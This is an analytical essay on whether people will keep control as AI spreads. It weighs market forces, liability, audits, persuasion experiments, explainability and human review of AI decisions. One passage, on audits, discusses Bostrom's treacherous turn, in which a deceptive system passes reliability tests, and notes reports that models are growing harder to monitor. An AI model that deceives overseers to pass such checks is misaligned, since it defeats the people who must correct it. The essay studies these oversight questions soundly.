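Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will do the most to keep people in control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They want regulation where market forces fall short. They point out that American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and clothing companies once competed by neglecting safety. These companies could do so because workers and customers suffered much of the harm and couldn't easily judge the danger beforehand. Inspections, liability and compulsory labels can stop this kind of competition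 by making firms bear the cost of the harm or by letting customers see the risk.

Suppose that an insurer can save £4 million a year by no longer reviewing its AI's decisions, but that dropping the review would do £6 million of harm to claimants. If the insurer has to pay for only £1 million of the harm, it gains £3 million by dropping the review. If it has to pay for all the harm, it loses £2 million, so it keeps its reviewers. Full liability has the same effect as the fine in the game between Northern and Southern, but it depends on the harm done, so nobody has to prove that the firm was rubber-stamping.

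Now suppose next year's model would do only £3 million of harm without review. The insurer would still pay for all of it, but would gain £1 million by dismissing the reviewers. The rule would still limit harm, as it should, but would no longer give the insurer a financial reason to keep people in the decision. Errors can discourage delegation only while there are enough of them, and the argument for a voluntary handover is about systems that make fewer errors than people.

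In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) reported that leading models had become far more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only 5 or 10 percentage points. Reliability here includes whether a system gives consistent results, copes with small changes, detects its own failures and fails in ways that people can repair. An AI agent that completes 70 per cent of its tasks might always succeed at the same ones, in which case a firm can safely give it those. Another agent might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it much less useful, but it would get the same score on the usual tests.

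He concluded that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without people. But he hopes reliability will keep improving and make automation easier, so even on his account this barrier may not last.

### Four self-driving car companies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that developed self-driving cars as evidence that safety is good for business. Waymo expanded cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. It lost its licence, fell behind and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accused of using its customers as testers, faced lawsuits and investigations, though Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much these would hurt the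 company.

Tesla remains an awkward case for this argument because its reputation has not kept it out of the robotaxi market. It launched a service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Waymo has had problems too, and recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Four companies are a small sample, and customers alone did not decide the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played only a "small but helpful role", but also that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. The market seems to have rewarded safety partly because a regulator could remove a company from it.

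The comparison also doesn't show that people keep making the decisions. Waymo, the most successful company, uses cars with no driver, and its passengers trust a system whose driving decisions nobody can fully explain. People are in control only in the sense that Waymo can change the software and the state can take the cars off the road, though that may well be enough for driving.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a case where this didn't work. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely on them more, and regulators were slow to act. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Proving that an algorithm harmed someone is much harder, and researchers still disagree about how much harm these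 algorithms do.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media. The insurer's model could resemble both. A man whose burst pipe the insurer refuses to cover knows about the refusal and can complain, but he can't see that the model tends to refuse people who seldom appeal. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be even harder to trace to any one company.

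The essay also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think needs a separate analysis. They see less reason for countries to race in civilian uses, because the country that has the accidents suffers most of the harm. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Leaving out military AI is reasonable, but it means the essay doesn't cover the area where rivals put the most pressure on each other to delegate.

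### Control without approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on a person approving every decision. They concede that this usually leads to rubber-stamping or to losing to a less safe competitor, but they regard it as an extreme form of oversight and think many other forms are less burdensome.

An audit checks how well a system is meeting its goals, before its release or at intervals afterwards. Monitoring alerts people when a system behaves unusually, so they step in only when necessary. A fail-safe puts a broken system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some measure passes a limit. Designers can also give a system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, or have it pass uncertain cases to a person. An insurer might let its model pay claims of up to £5,000 but not cancel policies. A circuit breaker could then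 stop the model from refusing claims if refusals doubled within a week.

The essay's example is the circuit breakers that regulators introduced on stock exchanges after the Flash Crash of 2010. They largely solve Wiener's problem of speed, but only for a danger the crash had already revealed. They work because prices are easy to measure and a pause in trading does little harm. An insurer could also pause its refusals, but a hospital can't pause treatment for sepsis.

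Audits are probably the best answer to Hendrycks's argument, because they are much cheaper than full review. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and its model refuses 10,000 of them. Experienced staff could pick 500 refusals at random and decide them again. If they found that 40 were wrong, or 8 per cent, the true rate would probably be between about 6 and 10 per cent. They would also find mistakes against people who never appeal, which the insurer's own error rate leaves out. This would mean redoing only one claim in 200, so a rival that skipped the audit would save very little. As the earlier calculation of growth rates showed, a small advantage can take decades to change an industry.

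The insurer would still need people who can judge a claim, so it would have to let some staff practise on real claims. It would also have to act on the results, which might be expensive if the model had become essential to the business.

Audits work less well against Bostrom's treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, but a treacherous system would pass those tests. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by looking inside a system and by using other AI systems. They may be right, but AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor suggests the problem isn't getting easier.

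### A prediction about persuasion

People couldn't keep control of a system that could talk them into anything, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become superhumanly persuasive, and wrote that this would make control much more tractable. They thought trained people are already close to the limit of human or machine persuasion, so AI would not do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. They made a similar prediction about forecasting elections and other political events.

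In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them reduced the gap but didn't close it.

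In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. A gift of up to £1 is even weaker evidence that AI can make people act against their own interests, and Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation low-stakes. The effects also faded, and about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, though the effect of human persuaders had disappeared by then.

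So their prediction, as worded, hasn't failed, but their reason for it looks much weaker. If people were already near the limit of persuasion in general, the AI should not have beaten world champions by so much. They also wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, yet speed seems to have been the AI's main advantage here. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The essay did say it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience, and its defenders could argue that slow typing is another, though an AI at work would not have to slow down.

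The experiments also found that persuasion depended on how many factual statements the AI made, and that inaccurate statements were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when the AI was making more false statements. A trained auditor with access to the files should do better than a volunteer in a chat, but she would be unwise to rely on the system's own explanation of why it refused a claim.

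### Chief executives on paper

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, from the same month as the essay, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a future much like the one Hendrycks fears. In it, "humans are CEOs on paper" but have to let AI make every decision because all their competitors do. She asked Narayanan whether we were heading there. He replied, "I think we're definitely headed for that world", but said he wasn't sure it was a safety risk.

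Taken literally, this concedes most of the argument for a voluntary handover. Competition makes the chief executive delegate, and she keeps formal but not effective control. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that people and organisations will stay in control and that controlling AI will become more and more of their work.

Narayanan may have meant something milder. He compared AI to the internet, which every company needs but which doesn't decide anyone's strategy. He also expects jobs to shift towards whatever AI can't yet do, so what it means to run a company will keep changing. In that case, chief executives would still make decisions, but different ones from today's. He thinks these changes will take decades, and that nobody can usefully reason yet about companies run entirely by AI.

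This fits the essay only if people keep the decisions that control depends on. A chief executive who sets the system's goals, chooses its auditors and can act on what they find may still be in charge. One who only signs what the system recommends is like the Roman slaveholder who, Wiener argued, must have been dominated by his more intelligent Greek slave.

In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan compared future office workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting. But a crane operator can see where the load is going and whether it has landed safely. A chief executive who follows an AI's advice to enter a new market may wait five years to learn whether the advice was good, and even then she won't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

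*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from the interview that "normal" is the wrong word for a technology that could make most of Apple's big decisions. One commenter replied that a chief executive might instead defer to many narrow systems. That sounds less like science fiction, but she would have no more control than with a single system if she couldn't judge any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say they never used "normal" to mean "mundane or predictable".

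### Critics and replies

A more serious disagreement is over what people add to an AI's decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have its help. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true almost by definition, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. It gives the example of chess, where the former champion Garry Kasparov long argued that a person and a computer together would beat the computer alone, but where, according to the post, the person had become useless by about 2013.

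Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can add little in chess, but they attribute this to speed and expect few important tasks to resemble chess. The post replies that AI also overtook people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed wasn't the obstacle. If many business decisions are like this, a manager who overrules the system, like the claims handler in the earlier example, will usually make things worse. Audits would still be useful, because finding a pattern of errors is a different task from making each decision better than the machine.

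Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI has so far affected jobs slowly, but thinks its risks are unusual enough to justify extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that their arguments about jobs and about risk were always separate. Slow diffusion protects jobs, but someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt. They would rather address misuse by strengthening society's defences than by restricting what companies can release. They think a restriction needs a stronger case if it comes before any proven harm, falls on people who didn't cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking.

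Slow diffusion also offers little protection inside the AI companies, which can start using a new model before anyone else has heard of it. In his keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that even this would quickly put everyone out of work. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay arguing that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The essay draws on two case studies, which is not much evidence in a field that changes so quickly.

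Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the AI companies and finding that they deferred to their systems across broad areas, letting them lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. Claude's dominant share of the work on Anthropic's code doesn't meet this test by itself, because writing code is not the same as leading a team or controlling a budget. Cotra and Narayanan both wanted AI companies to be more open about how they use their own systems, so that outsiders could tell if a company was deferring to them this broadly.

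## Whether people prefer accuracy to explanation

On 20 February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, who had earlier said that people should stop training radiologists, asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer. They had to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of its patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. He ended by asking, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" The essay *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* reproduces the tweet.

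If most people would choose the AI surgeon, their wish for explanations won't do much to slow delegation. Hinton seems to have thought the answer was obvious, but Baeza-Yates (2021) reports in *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* that most replies to his question were against the AI surgeon. People can also prefer a human surgeon without wanting to ban the AI. Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, would choose the human in many cases but thinks the AI should probably be legal.

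### Who the 90 per cent covers

Hinton's question assumes that the patient knows both cure rates and that they apply to her. The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the 10 per cent of patients the AI fails to cure. If its developers trained it mostly on white men, it might do consistently worse for black people and women.

Suppose the AI operates on 1,000 patients. It cures 760 of the 800 whose cases resemble its training data, and 140 of the 200 whose cases don't. That makes 900 cures, or 90 per cent, as Hinton specified, but the rate is 95 per cent for the larger group and 70 per cent for the smaller one. If the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of both groups, a patient in the smaller group should choose the human. A hospital that sent the larger group to the AI and the smaller group to the human would cure 920.

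*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* points out that the human's 80 per cent is also an average, covering many surgical teams. Some of these teams may do better than the AI, and some may owe their good results to picking easy cases.

The hospital could work all this out from records of who recovered, without any explanation from the AI. But it would need enough patients of each kind, and someone would have to think to record the trait that mattered. The records may contain no group similar to a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, and she would gain most from knowing how the AI works.

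Baeza-Yates also calls the choice a false one, because a human surgeon supported by an AI would be better than either alone. That is true if the surgeon can tell when to ignore the AI, which the claims handler in the earlier example could not do. His other suggestion seems more useful, which is to have standard tests for biased results and warnings, like those on medicines, about which patients the AI should not operate on.

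Hinton also assumes that the better surgeon has to be the opaque one. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has shown that models people can interpret sometimes work as well as black boxes. In those cases, people don't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. This seems more likely for a model that predicts something from a few facts about each person than for a robot that has to see and cut.

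### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes him noting that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies people's moods. If relying on such treatments is acceptable, using an AI that is reliable but opaque should be too.

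The usual reply is that trials show whether a drug works before doctors prescribe it widely. In a University of Toronto article, David Naylor, a physician and former president of the university, says that most medical AI tools are closer to diagnostic tests and can't reasonably go through the same kind of testing, although they still need careful validation. Naylor's point limits London's argument without refuting it, since London was defending only systems that have proved reliable. The reply also slightly overstates how rigorously medicine has tested its treatments. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, decades before the first modern randomised trials, so for a long time doctors had only their own experience to judge it by.

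A better reason for caution is that one good trial is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a drug, because a model is less stable. Aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, but a developer can update a model after the trial, and even an unchanged model may do worse on another hospital's records. Epic's sepsis model, for example, looked accurate until hospitals used it.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* makes a different objection, that patients want answers to their questions as well as a cure, and an opaque system can't give them reasons they could follow or evaluate. Hinton answers this sort of complaint by saying that people can't explain themselves either. For example, he says, they can read a handwritten number but can't describe how they do it. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that doctors often produce their reasons after the decision, and that these may not describe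 how they reached it. But a patient can at least question a doctor, and she might learn that he had overlooked an allergy even if his account of his own thinking was wrong.

Sometimes people mostly need the explanation. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions to withdraw treatment that can no longer help. Families often dispute these decisions because nobody has made clear whether the doctors think the treatment is useless or are rationing it. Families couldn't learn which reason applied from a more accurate forecast of survival, though such a forecast might still make up for the lack of an explanation.

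Hatherley (2025) argues in *Data over dialogue* that preferring a more accurate black box could itself harm patients, because a less accurate model that doctors can interpret might do more for patients' health. This could happen if, for example, doctors ignored good advice from the black box because they couldn't see the reason for it.

### When explanations cost accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of this trade-off, with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated 20 uses of AI for how important it was that people could understand the AI's decisions, even if it was accurate. The median rating was 4 out of 5 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. People gave much the same ratings whether the AI made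 the decision or only advised a person, which suggests that they don't see having a person make the decision as a substitute for an explanation.

Two representative samples gave averages of about 3.7. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the AI was sharing out something scarce, such as vaccines. They cared only slightly less when the AI was right 90 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent.

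Participants didn't have to give anything up when they made these ratings, so Nussberger and colleagues gave other people a slider with a completely accurate but inexplicable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. The participants set it for five kinds of decision, including reviewing insurance claims. The average setting was 0.32 points towards accuracy in the larger of the two main studies, which had 1,344 American participants, and 0.36 in the smaller one.

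The paper's title makes this result sound more decisive than it was. The preference for accuracy is about a quarter of a standard deviation, calculated from the published statistics, so many answers must have favoured explanation. The researchers also told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer "mistakes", and they admit the word may have made accuracy more attractive.

People favoured accuracy even more when the stakes were high, although they had rated explanations as most important in those cases. This effect was tiny in the larger study, but high stakes still did not make people insist on an explanation, as they might if the public were inclined to resist opaque systems. Nussberger and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people accept without understanding them. They warn that the debt is riskiest where several such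 systems interact, just as drugs that nobody understands may be dangerous in combination.

They also mention a real case of the kind Wiener lacked, one involving a computer. When a scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

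People given more time to think don't always choose accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing three imaginary systems. The first fully explained its decisions but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

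| Decision | Jurors choosing the most accurate system, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 9 |
| Dealing with an offender | 8 |

The stakes can't explain this pattern, since a criminal charge can ruin someone's life. The jurors' own reasons explain it better. One compared a person who receives a donated kidney to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. But a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there was one best person for a job, or that a machine could judge whether someone would reoffend. They seem to have wanted accuracy where they believed there was a right answer.

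The choice of witnesses may account for part of the difference. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient and a worker at a stroke charity, but in the other cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from the people the system would judge. Doctors may also see medical AI differently from patients, perhaps because they may have to answer for the decision afterwards. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

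If these jurors are typical, people should resist opaque systems less in hospitals than in courts. Insurance claims could resemble either case. There is often a right answer about whether a policy covers a burst pipe, but a policyholder who wants to appeal a refusal needs to know the reason for it.

### Resistance to simple formulas

The people in these studies judged imaginary systems and took the stated accuracy on trust. Professionals have known since the 1950s that formulas can beat them, and many have still preferred their own judgement.

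The American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules, on matters such as how students would do at college and whether prisoners would break parole. In all but one of about 20 studies, the rule did at least roughly as well as the expert. Meehl was still complaining in the 1980s that such evidence had hardly changed what clinicians did. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found that rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on how they analysed the data, the rules were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similarly modest advantage for the rules.

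Better performance was not enough to make clinicians delegate to the formulas, even though anyone could read the weights and work out the answer on paper. This counts against the first premise of the argument for a voluntary handover, at least where people who refuse don't lose out to competitors. It counts equally against the view that people resist machines mainly because they can't understand them.

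A 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey suggests that one reason people reject a more accurate model is that they have seen it make mistakes. Participants could earn money by betting on the accuracy of either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for instance of how well business students would do. Those who had first watched the model get some forecasts wrong were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

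In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people revised their estimates further towards advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from other people. The tasks included guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

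These results fit together fairly well. Logg's participants generally had no feedback on whether the algorithm was right, so they had no reason to doubt their belief that algorithms are good with numbers. Dietvorst's participants saw the algorithm make mistakes, and people seem to forgive a human forecaster's mistakes more readily than a machine's. Experts also have more confidence in themselves to begin with. A 2025 review in *Psychological Bulletin* by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, which pooled 163 studies, suggests that in general people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the task requires attention to them as individuals, and prefer a person otherwise.

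This rule depends on how capable people think the AI is. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. Opacity may even attract these people to AI.

Dietvorst and his colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. An insurer could presumably win over reluctant claims handlers by letting them change each payment by a few pounds. Many of them might be content with this small amount of formal control, even though they would have almost no effective control.

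### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Meehl's clinicians had to look up a formula, put in the numbers and accept a result without an explanation. A chatbot is far easier to consult, and it gives its answer in confident prose with reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants, including a small online sample.

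The experiment used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example of this kind of puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as often as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short justification either way.

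In the first experiment 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. The second put some people under a 30-second limit for each puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had got it right. The percentages of correct answers in the first and third were:

| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
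| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment their confidence averaged 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who worked alone, and it didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

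The time limit cut the accuracy of people working without the chatbot from 47 to 33 per cent. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when it was right and only 12 per cent when it was wrong. They were faster and often better than they would have been alone, but had almost no protection against its errors.

Some press accounts say people accepted the wrong answers 73 per cent of the time and others say about 80, and both figures are in the paper. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments, they followed it in 73.2 per cent of cases, rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7 per cent, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 per cent. The overall rate is lower largely because reward and feedback reduced it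 to 57.9 per cent among the people who received them.

Both figures cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat, as Shaw explained to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, so they don't mean that people accept whatever a chatbot tells them three-quarters of the time. Of all the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong in the first experiment, people opened the chat for about 53 per cent, and so followed its wrong answer on about 42 per cent of the total.

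Even this overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway. Someone who wrote "10 cents" after asking it about the bat and ball might have written the same without asking. A better measure is the fall in accuracy, which was 14 points across all the puzzles in the first experiment. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points, which is still a lot.

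Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They don't think it is always irrational, and their figures support this view. The average of 71.0 and 31.5 is about 51 per cent, so people with a chatbot that was wrong roughly half the time still did slightly better than people without one. Participants also didn't know that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot, so they had good reason to expect the usual GPT-4o.

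Reward and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20 to 42 per cent. Shaw and Nave take this as a sign that surrender can be reduced. But people given reward and feedback also did much better without AI. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their scores by about 19 points from that level, compared with 12 points for people given neither. The comparison is rough, because each person answered only one puzzle without AI, but it gives little reason to think that motivated people were safe from the chatbot's mistakes.

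In 2026, Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi ran a study with an AI that was usually wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, they asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Without AI, people were right 27 per cent of the time and said they didn't know 44 per cent of the time. With it, those figures fell to 9 and 3 per cent, while their confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. Paying people for correct answers raised accuracy only to 16 per cent.

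The Next Web reports that the researchers chose a weak model so that nobody could explain the result as sensible reliance on a good tool. This doesn't quite rule out that explanation, because people who have had hundreds of correct answers from chatbots might reasonably expect another, and few would guess that this one knew so little about football kits. But it's harder to excuse them for almost never admitting ignorance, when "I don't know" had been the most common response without AI.

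In both experiments, people relied on an AI that seemed competent, whether or not it was. The argument that people will voluntarily hand over control usually starts from systems that perform better. If people judge by appearances instead, they may hand over control earlier than the argument implies, to systems that perform worse than they do. They may also refuse better systems that make a poor impression, as Meehl's clinicians did.

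Such mistakes last longer when people don't find out about them. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it fail, perhaps too readily, and Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they learned the result after every puzzle. An insurer's staff seldom hear about a wrong refusal unless the claimant appeals, so they rarely have reason to lower their opinion of the model.

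These experiments were short and had low stakes, since no participant would lose a job or a patient over a wrong answer. They still show that people can go along with an opaque system without deciding to trust it and without a competitor forcing them to. The effect of such habits on people's skills is a separate question, because people can accept answers they would have been able to check.

### What people tell pollsters

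In surveys, people sound much less willing to hand over decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a British survey, published in 2018, in which 2,074 adults said how comfortable they were with fully automating more decisions as automated systems become more accurate and consistent. About 64 per cent were not very or not at all comfortable, and only 26 per cent were fairly or very comfortable.

People who give such answers may still accept a particular system. The organisers of the citizens' juries picked jurors whose views roughly matched the survey's, and 23 of the 36 had said they were uncomfortable. Yet 33 of the 36, including at least 20 of the uncomfortable jurors, chose the most accurate system for matching kidneys, although it gave no explanations. Five days of evidence may have changed some minds, but the survey also asked about decisions in general, and respondents didn't have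 to give anything up to answer it. Nor did Nussberger's participants when they rated explanations as important. The survey is therefore poor evidence that individuals will refuse to delegate, but better evidence that they would vote for limits that applied to everyone, since supporting such a rule doesn't require a voter to act before others do.

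## Whether firms keep checking systems that outperform their staff

An insurer that buys a system more accurate than its staff must still decide whether to pay someone to check it. Its managers may distrust the system and want a person to review every claim. This reduces mistakes only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces by overruling correct decisions.

### When review adds errors

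Suppose an insurer's system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the errors but wrongly overrules 38 of the 950 correct decisions (4 per cent). Her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 68, and the insurer also has to pay her salary.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she overrules. Review reduces the number of errors only if

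*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. For the left side to be larger, more than half of her overrulings have to be right. She overruled 58 decisions, and 20 of those overrulings, or 34 per cent, were right.

A better system makes the condition harder to meet, because it leaves her fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. The same reviewer would have these effects on 1,000 claims:

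| System's errors | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she overrules | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| 100 | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 46 |

The insurer's reviewer does more good than harm as long as the system gets more than about 9 per cent of claims wrong. If it gets 1 per cent wrong, she would have to cut her wrong overrulings from 4 per cent to below 0.4 per cent, while still catching the same share of errors. That would be difficult, because the errors a very good system still makes are probably the hard ones. The insurer could tell her to overrule less often, but she would then catch fewer errors too, unless she knows which of her doubts are sound.

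Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but some matter far more than others. Suppose one of the system's 50 errors would cost as much as 100 ordinary ones, for instance because the insurer refuses urgent repairs and the house collapses. If the reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of catching any given error, she saves the insurer the cost of about 60 ordinary errors on average and introduces 38, so it should keep her if her salary is less than the net saving. When the system errs on 5 per cent of claims, her review covers the cost of its own mistakes if the errors she catches cost on average 1.9 times as much as those she introduces. When the system errs on 1 per cent, they have to cost 9.9 times as much. This assumes that she is as likely to catch a disastrous error as an ordinary one, and that she never introduces a disastrous error herself.

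The insurer could also send her only the doubtful claims. If the system can pick out the 100 claims with the lowest confidence scores, and 30 of its 50 errors are among them, she catches 12 errors and wrongly changes about 3 correct decisions. Total errors fall from 50 to 41, and she does a tenth of the work.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tests something similar on assessments of 324 chest X-rays by 159 radiologists, comparing AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with AI. When radiologists' time was treated as free, a rule for choosing among the three brought the estimated probability of disease about 2.5 percentage points closer to the truth than using the best single arrangement for every case. As their time became more expensive, the gain shrank until the best rule was to use AI alone. Selective review can therefore help even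 when the AI is better on average, but here it helped so little that a hospital might reasonably decide not to pay for it.

### Radiologists, judges and recruiters

In real work, it is hard to measure how often experts are right to overrule a system, because often nobody learns the right answer. It is much easier to measure how often they overrule it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs, using records of 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from before and after the change. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported in the first year and 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI reported no clot, they agreed about 97 per cent of the time throughout.

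The fall could mean that radiologists learned from experience that the AI was usually right, or it could be automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't claim to know which. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but few scans involve a disagreement, so even a serious change in the quality of these decisions might not noticeably affect the death rate.

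Later scans don't show who was right either. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI hadn't reported. In 54 per cent of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the new scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. Only 3.8 per cent of all patients returned so soon, and they may not be typical.

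The danger of missing a clot is a good reason to keep radiologists involved. More than 30 per cent of patients with an untreated clot of this kind die, compared with less than 10 per cent of those who get appropriate treatment. In 1.6 per cent of scans, radiologists diagnosed a clot when the AI had found none. Even if most of these diagnoses were wrong, the few correct ones could have justified the rest, though needless blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding.

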